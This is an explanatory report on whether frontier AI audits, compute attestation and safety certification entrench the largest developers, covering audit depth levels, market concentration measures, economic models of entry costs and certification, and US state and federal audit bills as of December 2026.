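# Do AI Audits, Compute Attestation and Safety Certification Entrench the Largest Developers?

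## What are these checks, and what would entrenchment look like?

AI audits, compute attestation and safety certification are ways for outsiders to check what a company says about the safety of its AI. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. They keep most of the information about the safety of those models internal, including test results, training records, security arrangements and the reasons for a release. Governments, customers and insurers have therefore had to take much of what the companies say on trust. Legislators have started to demand checks, and the first compulsory audits of frontier developers begin in 2028.

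Checks take money and staff time, which a large company can usually spare more easily than a small one. Critics therefore suspect that safety rules will protect the biggest developers from competition as well as the public from dangerous models. Entrenchment means a lasting increase in the largest developers' advantage that would not have occurred without the rules.

### The kinds of check

An audit is an outside party's examination of a developer's models, practices or legal compliance, using non-public information. A familiar example is an accounting firm examining a listed company's books and giving an opinion on them. An AI auditor might get access to an unreleased model with its safety filters switched off, try to make it write working attack code, and then read internal records to see whether the company followed its own release procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler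 and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of auditing. Outside tests of a chatbot's public version are useful, but they are not audits in this sense.

Compute attestation is cryptographically signed evidence from hardware about what it is, where it is or what it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, then uses its key to sign the fingerprint together with the random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. A hospital that rents computing power could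 use this to confirm that the remote machine has a genuine chip running the agreed program before sending it any patient records. The signature can show which program ran, but not whether that program is safe. Auditors have also begun to use the technique. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, used protected areas of Nvidia chips so that each side could keep its secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

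Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or company meets a standard. For example, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, a certification body inspects a company's policies and records and, if they conform, issues a certificate that the company can show to customers. Certifiers usually audit first, but an audit report may contain pages of findings and reservations, whereas a certificate gives a yes-or-no result that a buyer can easily write into a contract. Brundage and colleagues want AI certificates to lapse or drop a grade when the model, its safety settings or the way it reaches users changes materially. Developers update models often, so certification would be a recurring expense under that design.

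Checks can be public or private, and either kind can be compulsory or voluntary. Aircraft designs must be certified by public aviation authorities, and the law requires listed companies to have private firms audit their accounts. In AI, public bodies in Britain and the United States have tested models before release with the developers' consent, and have found problems that the developers then fixed. Private testers mostly work under individually negotiated contracts, which give developers a good deal of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. An independent verification organization (IVO) would be a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers.

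Voluntary audits can also become compulsory in practice without a new law. If government departments and large firms buy only audited models, a developer that wants their business has little choice but to have its models audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into public procurement and expect incentives of this kind to make auditing "a normal part of market entry". They see this as a sign of a healthy system, but someone worried about barriers to entry could object to the same outcome.

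### How deep an audit goes

AI audits range from light to deep, which matters for competition because they cost different amounts. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | What auditors get | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice |
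| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; trouble in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains |
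| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independent audit teams; short-notice inspections; hardware attestation | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being tested is the one customers use. The upper levels address the possibility that the company is lying. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its designers intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The kinds of check merge at this level because the auditor relies on attestation from the hardware.

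The proposal treats AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier developer and calls for those nearest the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both estimates were "uncertain" and depended on heavy investment soon. Its cost estimates, given "with very high uncertainty", range from about $300,000 for a light engagement to several million dollars a year for the deepest.

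One feature of the scheme could favor small companies. An AAL-1 audit of a single system reveals little about a company that runs dozens of others, some of them only internally, but it covers nearly all of a company that does little besides develop that system. If a rule required assurance about the whole company and set the depth of the audit accordingly, a small specialist would have less to do than a giant. Requiring the same level of audit for every company would remove this advantage.

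### The market in late 2026

The companies that a rule might entrench already lead a concentrated market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known sellers of closed models, which customers can use only through services run by the developer or its partners. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models.

Cost keeps the number low. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI and puts the most expensive training run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI prices a run with a short formula:

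cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

US state laws usually set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. Epoch puts the chip's peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed (its utilisation), a training run at the threshold needs about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

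The final training run is only the last step. Epoch has estimated that final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, according to a CIO.com article, *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026). Most of the money went on scaling work, artificial training data and basic research. An entrant can copy some of what the leaders learned, so it need not spend as much on this work relative to the final run, but it would still need to budget for more than the final run.

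Audit rules did not cause the leaders' spending to grow by more than an order of magnitude, or produce the finances behind it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Its revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), discussing the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its future compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion.

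Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, form a more crowded field that trails the closed models. To measure the gap, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships trailed by similar margins on release, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

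Other measures give different lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, in which case the shorter figures understate the lag. Most of these results fall between three and ten months.

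These followers include Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world. Its model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the state of the art, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the more demanding AAL-2 might apply to companies whose systems came within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Their framework deals mainly with closed models, but on capability alone that threshold would cover Moonshot but not Amazon.

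### Measuring entrenchment

To detect entrenchment, economists would look at how many firms enter and leave the market, how sales are divided among those that remain, what customers pay, and how far other developers trail the leaders. Each of these measures can mislead. Exit can be hard to see, because a developer may stay in business but stop training frontier models, keep its next model out of one country, or sell itself to a larger rival. Price comparisons have to hold capability fixed, because a new model sold at last year's price is a better product.

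The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual summary of market shares, is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest closes and the largest takes over all its sales, the shares become 50, 30 and 20%, and the index rises to 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

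A market can stay very concentrated while its leader changes, so a high index does not by itself show entrenchment, which means the same firm staying on top. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) gives revenue run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a year) that imply about $21 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was above $40 billion and Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion. If these two firms were the whole market, which they are not, the index would have fallen only from 5,800 to about 5,300, even though the leader changed within eight months.

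The index misses competition from open-weight models for a different reason. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machines may pay the developer nothing, so revenue shares understate how much the model competes with others. Prices reflect that competition better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. If a rule drove open models out of the market, the first sign might be that closed models stopped getting cheaper.

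The gap in days can mislead too. Raschka compares publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an audit rule delayed each closed release by two months but left open-weight releases alone, the measured gap would shrink by about two months, even though no follower had improved and the leaders were still using their best models internally.

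### The market without the rule

Entrenchment is defined by comparison with the same market over the same period without the rule, so none of these numbers is enough to show it. Suppose the two largest developers hold 70% of sales when a rule takes effect and 80% three years later. If the rising cost of compute alone would have taken them to 78%, the rule is responsible for only two of the ten percentage points they gained. A rule can also entrench them while the market becomes more competitive. If their share falls from 70% to 65% but would have fallen to 55% without the rule, the rule has entrenched them by ten points.

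Researchers can't observe how a market would have developed without a rule, so they compare firms under the rule with similar firms outside it, such as those just below a size threshold or in a neighbouring country without the law. They measure how much each group changed and attribute the difference to the rule. This works best with many firms and separate markets. Frontier AI has few firms, they sell worldwide, and a company that changes its practices for one government often changes them everywhere, so the rule also affects the comparison group. Compulsory frontier audits also have no period of operation to study yet. For now, most of the evidence has to come from industries where similar rules have existed long enough for their effects to be recorded.

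Even clear evidence that a rule entrenches the largest developers would not settle whether the rule is good. Aircraft certification makes it very expensive to start an aircraft company, but few passengers would want to abolish it. A rule that adds two percentage points to the leaders' market share might also prevent a disaster, while a rule that has no effect on competition might check nothing important. Harm to competition is one of several drawbacks to weigh against a rule's safety benefits. It matters most when a different design, such as a lighter audit for smaller firms or a public subsidy for the fee, would have provided the same safety with less harm to competition.

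## How can a verification rule help or hurt smaller competitors?

A verification rule raises the cost of competing and gives buyers new information. The extra cost tends to favour large firms, which can spread it over more sales. The information tends to help little-known firms, because customers no longer have to rely on a familiar name. Economists have studied both effects for decades in markets such as used cars, medicine and drugs, and a few have recently built models of the AI industry.

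### Fixed costs and the number of firms

A simple model shows how a fixed cost limits the number of competitors. Identical firms decide whether to enter a market. Each one that enters pays a fixed cost F and then chooses how much to sell. The price is P = a − Q, where Q is the total that all firms sell, and each unit costs c to produce. With n firms in the market, each earns

profit = ((a − c)/(n + 1))² − F

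Firms keep entering until one more would lose money. Suppose a − c is 100 and the fixed cost F is 90. With nine firms, each makes 100 before paying the fixed cost, so each keeps 10. If a tenth entered, each would make only about 83, less than the fixed cost, so the tenth stays out. The table shows what happens when an audit raises the fixed cost.

| Fixed cost per firm | Number of firms | Profit of each | Price minus production cost |
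|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 91 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 101 | 8 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| 130 | 7 | 26.3 | 12.5 |

An audit that costs 1 leaves all nine firms in the market, while one that costs 40 leaves room for only seven. The effect depends on how large the audit's cost is relative to the existing entry cost. If the market were a hundred times as valuable and the entry cost were 9,000, an audit that costs 40 would leave all nine firms in place.

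The lightest audit in the estimate by Brundage and colleagues costs $300,000, which would add about 0.2% to the $140 million cost of a training run at the frontier threshold. A $5 million audit would add less than 4%. In this model, neither would much change the number of frontier developers. But for a company that spends $5 million training a specialised model, a $5 million audit would double the cost of entry. Audit fees are also only part of the cost of complying.

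The model describes the long run. A firm that has already paid its 90 cannot get it back by leaving the market, so it might accept the extra 40 for a while. That period is short in frontier AI, because developers have to pay for training again with each generation of models.

The model assumes identical firms, so we can't use it to predict which would leave. Real firms differ a great deal. A $3 million annual bill is a tenth of revenue for a company with $30 million in annual sales, and less than 0.02% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone.

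Society can be better off with fewer firms. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that free entry tends to attract too many firms when their products are identical. Part of an entrant's profit comes from customers it takes from other firms, but its set-up cost is a real cost to society. In the linear model above, seven firms enter when three would be best, and thirteen enter when five would be best. A licence fee could therefore raise total welfare.

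An audit differs from a licence fee because it uses up skilled people's time. In the example, buyers and firms together gain 4,140 when nine firms pay 90 each. If each firm must pay another 40 as a tax, seven firms remain and the total rises to about 4,292, counting the tax revenue. If the 40 pays for auditors' work instead, the total falls to about 4,012, before counting any gain in safety. Buyers lose in both cases because the price goes up. Mankiw and Whinston also found that free entry can bring in too few firms when buyers value variety, which may better describe the market for AI models with different strengths.

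### When a leader gains from a rule that also burdens it

The seven surviving companies in the last row of the table earn more than twice as much as the original nine did, although each pays 40 more. A company can therefore profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens in a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors.

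Suppose a rule makes each unit more expensive to produce. The small firms cut their output and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost. That price rise is

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × s ÷ (s + d)

Here s is how many more units the rivals would supply if the price rose by $1, and d is how many fewer units buyers would purchase. Say the rule adds $6 to the rivals' cost per unit and $2 to the leader's. If s is 2 and d is 1, the price rises by $4 and the leader gains $2 a unit. If buyers are more sensitive to price and d is 10, the price rises by only $1 and the leader loses $1 a unit. A leading AI developer would therefore gain less from a rule if its customers could easily switch to models the rule doesn't cover.

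Salop and Scheffman listed product standards and other government regulations among the ways a leading firm can raise its rivals' costs. They thought this strategy more credible than selling below cost to ruin a competitor, because the leader does not have to lose money first. It may also cost the leader very little, because a compulsory standard can shut rivals out while hardly affecting a firm that already meets it.

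Their formula applies to costs that grow with output, such as monitoring every query or paying extra for chips that support attestation. An annual audit fee is a fixed cost, since serving one more customer does not increase it. When a rule raises variable costs, a leader usually gains only if its own costs rise by less than its rivals'. Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that when a rule raises fixed costs, the leader can gain even if its own rise by more. Suppose that in the example above the rivals' fixed cost rises from 90 to 101 and the leader's rises from 90 to 110. One rival leaves, and the leader's profit rises from 10 to about 13.5.

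The increase must be large enough to push out at least one rival (the step from 90 to 91 just costs everyone 1), and the leader must stay. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals will expect it to stay, because a company that planned to leave would have had no reason to raise costs. That reasoning fits a company that lobbied for the rule. If legislators acted on their own initiative, cash reserves are probably a better guide to which companies survive.

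Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, found that an increase in entry costs deters more entry when the same investors own parts of several firms.

### Delay and uncertainty

Delays also do the most harm to companies with little cash. Suppose a start-up has $30 million in the bank, spends $5 million a month, and expects its first real income when it releases a new model. Waiting three months for an audit would use up half its money. A large developer may lose more in delayed sales, but it can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

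Uncertainty about the cost of compliance can also hurt small developers more than large ones. If compliance will cost either $2 million or $10 million, with equal probability, a company with $8 million to spare could afford the average bill of $6 million but has a 50% chance of a bill it can't pay. Investors may decide not to fund it because of that risk. For a large company, mainly the average matters. A deadline for the auditor or a cap on the fee could therefore be worth more to a small developer than a modest cut in the average price.

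### When a certificate replaces a reputation

A verification rule can also help smaller competitors by giving buyers information. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so they offer a price that suits average quality. That price is too low for sellers of the best products, who withdraw, and average quality falls. Brand names are one remedy, because a company with a valuable name has something to lose if it sells a bad product, but a new company has no such name to put at risk.

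Suppose a hospital values a safe AI product at 100 and an unsafe one at zero. It thinks an unknown entrant's product is 50% likely to be safe, so it will pay the entrant 50. If a certificate it trusts removes the doubt, it will pay 100. The hospital already thinks a famous developer's product is 95% likely to be safe, so that developer can charge 95 without a certificate and 100 with one. The certificate adds 50 to the entrant's price but only 5 to the famous developer's. If serving the hospital costs 60, the entrant cannot profitably sell to it without the certificate.

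The benefit shrinks if the test is poor. If half of all unsafe products also pass, a certified product is safe with probability two thirds, and the hospital will pay about 67. If every product passes, the price goes back to 50. A bad scheme can even mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites Edelman's finding that websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

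Trading cards provide some evidence that certificates can substitute for a good reputation. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers can pay a grading company to certify a card, describe its condition themselves, or make no claim. Sellers with better reputations were somewhat less likely to pay for grading and more likely to rely on their own description. A good reputation raised the price of cards that sellers had graded themselves, but certified cards from well-regarded sellers sold for slightly less. The researchers could not readily explain this lower price.

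This fits the idea that certificates matter most to sellers whom buyers don't yet trust. But the sellers chose whether to certify, so other differences between them may explain part of it. The comparison with AI audits is also imperfect, because a grader can inspect the whole card, while an AI auditor sees only a sample of what a model can do.

Sellers had a third party grade only 4% of the listed cards, and they did so mostly for the valuable ones. In Kido and Ohtsubo's theoretical model, certification is better than making no claim when

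value of a good item ≥ fee ÷ (1 − probability that an unlabelled item is good)

In the hospital example, certification is worth up to 50 per sale. But AI audits cost roughly the same however many customers the developer has. If the fee is 1,000, the entrant needs 20 sales at an extra 50 each to recover it. A company with 10 customers would recover only 500, so it would lose money under a compulsory scheme, whereas under a voluntary one it could skip the certificate.

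Even a voluntary scheme can hurt a company that skips it. Once most safe developers have certificates, buyers may reasonably suspect any developer without one. The price of a safe but uncertified product could then fall from 50 towards zero, although the product has not changed.

### Minimum standards, and who sets them

Governments can also ban products that fall below a minimum standard. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, showed that such a ban can improve a market when buyers cannot judge quality. For example, three developers might sell products that are worth 20, 60 and 100 to a buyer and cost 10, 45 and 70 to supply. Buyers who cannot tell the products apart will pay the average value, 60, so the best developer withdraws because its cost is 70. The average then falls to 40, and the middle developer withdraws too. Only the worst product remains, at a price of 20 and a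 total gain of 10 (its value minus its cost).

Suppose the government bans any product worth less than 50. The other two products are worth 80 on average, so their developers can return to the market, while the ban excludes the third. The total gain rises to 45. If the government sets the minimum at 80 instead, only the best product is left, and the total gain drops to 30.

The best developer would prefer the higher bar because it earns 10 when it shares the market and 30 when it has the market to itself. Leland similarly concluded that professions and industries that set their own standards are likely to set them too high. Whether AI companies can do the same depends on their influence over the rules.

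According to a summary of Leland's model by the blog Healthcare Economist, a standard does most good when buyers care a lot about quality and don't cut their purchases much as prices rise, and when extra quality is cheap to provide. Leland also assumes that better sellers have higher costs. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that licensing is no longer always desirable if better sellers have lower opportunity costs instead. This may be relevant to AI. If the largest developers can make models safe more cheaply than anyone else, low prices won't drive them out of the market, so a standard would do less good.

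The economist Jonathan Berk argues that standards can leave consumers worse off. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), he points out that prices already fall when buyers know that a market contains charlatans, and that forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices again. This objection is serious when the buyer bears the risk, because the buyer also gets the discount. It is much weaker for an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the people who would lose electricity never got a discount.

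A monopoly certifier can also take a large share of the value that trade creates, even if it reveals little about the products it tests. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that can choose how much of what it learns to reveal. In many cases, its best policy is to reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

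In the hospital example, if certification is voluntary, a monopoly certifier could charge the entrant at most 50 per sale, the difference between the two prices. But if the law forbids uncertified sales, the entrant can't sell anything without a certificate, so the certifier could charge almost the entrant's whole margin, which is 100 minus production costs. A safe entrant could then be worse off than before certificates existed. A government that makes certification compulsory therefore has more reason to license several certifiers or limit their fees.

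Lizzeri's later work with Albano, *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), is more encouraging about quality. A certifier gives sellers a reason to improve their products and makes the market more efficient, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers could see it themselves.

### Formal models of AI markets

The results so far come from general economics. Several recent papers model AI developers directly, but they are mathematical arguments, and none measures the effects of an actual rule. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about the industry.

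*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how unequal safety pressure affects market entry. In its theoretical model, an incumbent and an entrant each divide their training data between making an AI system useful and making it safe. The incumbent faces a stricter safety limit because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Meeting that limit reduces its system's performance, so the entrant can overtake it with less data. Even if the incumbent has unlimited data, the entrant needs only a finite amount.

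The entrant's advantage disappears quickly as the two limits converge. With settings drawn from language model research, halving the gap between the limits multiplies the data the entrant needs by about eight, rising to about fifteen once the gap is small. Holding every developer to the same verified standard would narrow the gap, while exempting small developers would preserve it. However, the model assumes that safety trades off against performance and that data is the only barrier to entry. Its entrant also succeeds by being less safe, which a safety regulator would not want to encourage.

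Most AI companies build products on frontier models that other companies train, and a rule can affect the two groups differently. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one AI model provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The provider may invest too little in safety because the agencies receive part of the benefit. A minimum standard for either side increases investment, but a strict one reduces profits and may cause the provider to leave the market. Tsoy's model covers routine errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. It has only one provider, so it cannot show whether a small provider would leave before a large one.

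*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) argues that a weak standard applied only to the companies adapting an AI model can make products less safe. Well-chosen standards for both those companies and the model's developer can leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and its omission of competition and bargaining. So the effect may depend on how these markets work in practice.

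Better information can also shift profits from small firms to large ones. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) studied a market with one model provider and two firms that build on its model. Policies that made companies compete harder on quality always benefited consumers and the provider at the two firms' expense. A certificate that makes products easier to compare might have the same effect. It could help an unknown company win its first customers but still lower the profits of companies like it, with some of the money going to the developer that supplies them.

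Some verification rules require developers to publish information. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a market with an incumbent developer, one customer that adapts the incumbent's AI model, and an entrant that arrives later. In that market, the more the incumbent publishes, the easier it is for the customer to adapt either developer's model. But the more the customer uses the incumbent's model, the easier that model becomes to adapt, which gives the customer less reason to switch.

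When this learning is strong, the incumbent charges a low fee at first so that the customer builds up experience and stays. A law that requires full openness can make the entrant so attractive that the incumbent can no longer keep the customer. The incumbent then raises its early fee to earn what it can before the customer leaves. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if this early loss is greater than the later gain from easier switching, which leaves society as a whole worse off even though the entrant wins the customer. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models. Full openness is also an extreme case that reveals far more than an auditor's confidential report would.

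*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how an incumbent can pass a check without doing much about safety. A vendor has to reach a visible minimum of documentation to make a sale. It can also spend money on reducing harm, which is harder to see. Customers who would find it expensive to switch have little reason to monitor the vendor, since they could do little with what they found. The vendor therefore meets only the visible minimum and invests less in safety than society would want.

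In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, it is 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The model has no competing vendor, so it does not directly cover entry by competitors. But challengers also need easier switching to win customers, so it is one of the few measures here that could improve both safety and competition.

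### When each effect dominates

A smaller developer gains from a compulsory check if

rise in its price × number of sales > cost of the audit + cost of the delay

A verification rule helps a smaller developer most when buyers care about safety, don't yet know the developer, and trust the test, and when the developer has enough customers to spread the cost over. The burden is smallest when the audit is cheap compared with the existing cost of entering the market, the result arrives on a predictable date, and several certifiers compete for the work. Buyers already know Amazon, so a certificate would help it less than it would help a start-up with an equally good model.

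The largest developers gain when a verification rule pushes out competitors that their customers would otherwise have used. This is most likely if complying is expensive for those competitors, if customers have few alternatives that the rule does not cover, and if the largest developers already do most of what it requires. They may gain even if they pay more to comply than anyone else, as long as they stay in the market and a rival leaves.

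The effect on smaller competitors also depends heavily on who an unsafe model would harm. A hospital has good reason to pay more for a system that protects patient records, because it would have to deal with any leak, so a privacy certificate could earn an unknown supplier more than it costs. An audit of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mainly protects people who never bought the model. Customers may pay little or nothing extra for that, which would leave a small developer to cover the cost of the audit without being able to charge much more.

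## Who has to be verified, and do size thresholds protect smaller developers?

Only one enacted US law requires AI developers to have an outside audit. The audits start in January 2028 and will probably cover between five and ten companies. Bills in California, New York and Congress would go further. The European Union's AI Act also requires outside assessment of some AI systems, but the requirement depends mostly on what the system is for and little on the developer's size.

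| Rule | Whom it reaches | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Annual independent audit | Enacted; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | None | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors and verification organisations | None required of developers | Signed September 2026; auditor registry due by January 2029 |
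| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | None | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| New York A11636 | Large frontier developers | Annual third-party verification | In committee |
| Great American AI Act | Over $500 million in revenue | Audits by a licensed IVO | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Annual audit; the top tier also needs a licensed IVO | In committee |
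| California Assure Act | More companies than SB 53 | Auditors placed inside companies | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Depends on use, or on training compute | Outside assessment of some high-risk systems | Partly in force |

### The American rules

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls and identifies any material departures from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state. A company that crosses the $500 million threshold after the law takes effect has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

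A company below that line still has duties if it has trained a frontier model. It must publish a report on each new frontier model before release, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It is exempt from the audit, the published safety framework and the regular summaries of risks from internal use. A company that has not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the act.

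California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds, according to Vensure's *California enacts new safety and disclose requirements for AI systems*, and divides the duties similarly. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any part outside evaluators played, according to the National Law Review, but they don't have to hire evaluators.

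California nearly required audits before Illinois did. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. In an earlier analysis, the committee had explained that audits would start late to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

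The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate AI verifiers and auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered work after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. Neither requires developers to buy audits, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she expects "more required or expected audits" to follow.

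New York's RAISE Act, the third state law that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts as enacted, also relies on disclosure. Bill A11636, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add a yearly outside report on whether each large frontier developer had followed its own safety framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. Until January 2029, developers could choose any verifier without financial ties to them. After that, they could choose only state-accredited ones. The bill went to committee in July 2026 and will lapse when the legislative session ends at the end of the year unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

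In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have produced two versions of a national system. The earlier one, a discussion draft, would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed IVO and would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The audits would take place twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

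The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with four other members, replaces the single threshold with two tiers. Both are based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and would need an annual audit of compliance with its own framework. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a very large developer would also have to retain an IVO, which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough.

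The FRONTIER Act would also override Illinois's audit rule. But MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled in September, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees in July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

California's proposed Assure Act, introduced on 7 December, would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the act would also extend the state's rules to more companies. A start-up that is exempt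 today may no longer be exempt when its next model is ready.

### Which companies are over the line

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so any list of the companies above both thresholds is an estimate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in a single quarter, enough for about 70 such runs. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test and have probably trained large enough models. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also have the revenue, but their compute is harder to estimate, and a state might struggle to make them admit an auditor.

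Both tests matter, because a company can be large by one measure and small by another. The table compares four imaginary companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | $50 million | $2 billion | No audit | Annual audit |
| Engineering group with one frontier model | $2 billion | $300 million | Annual audit | No audit |
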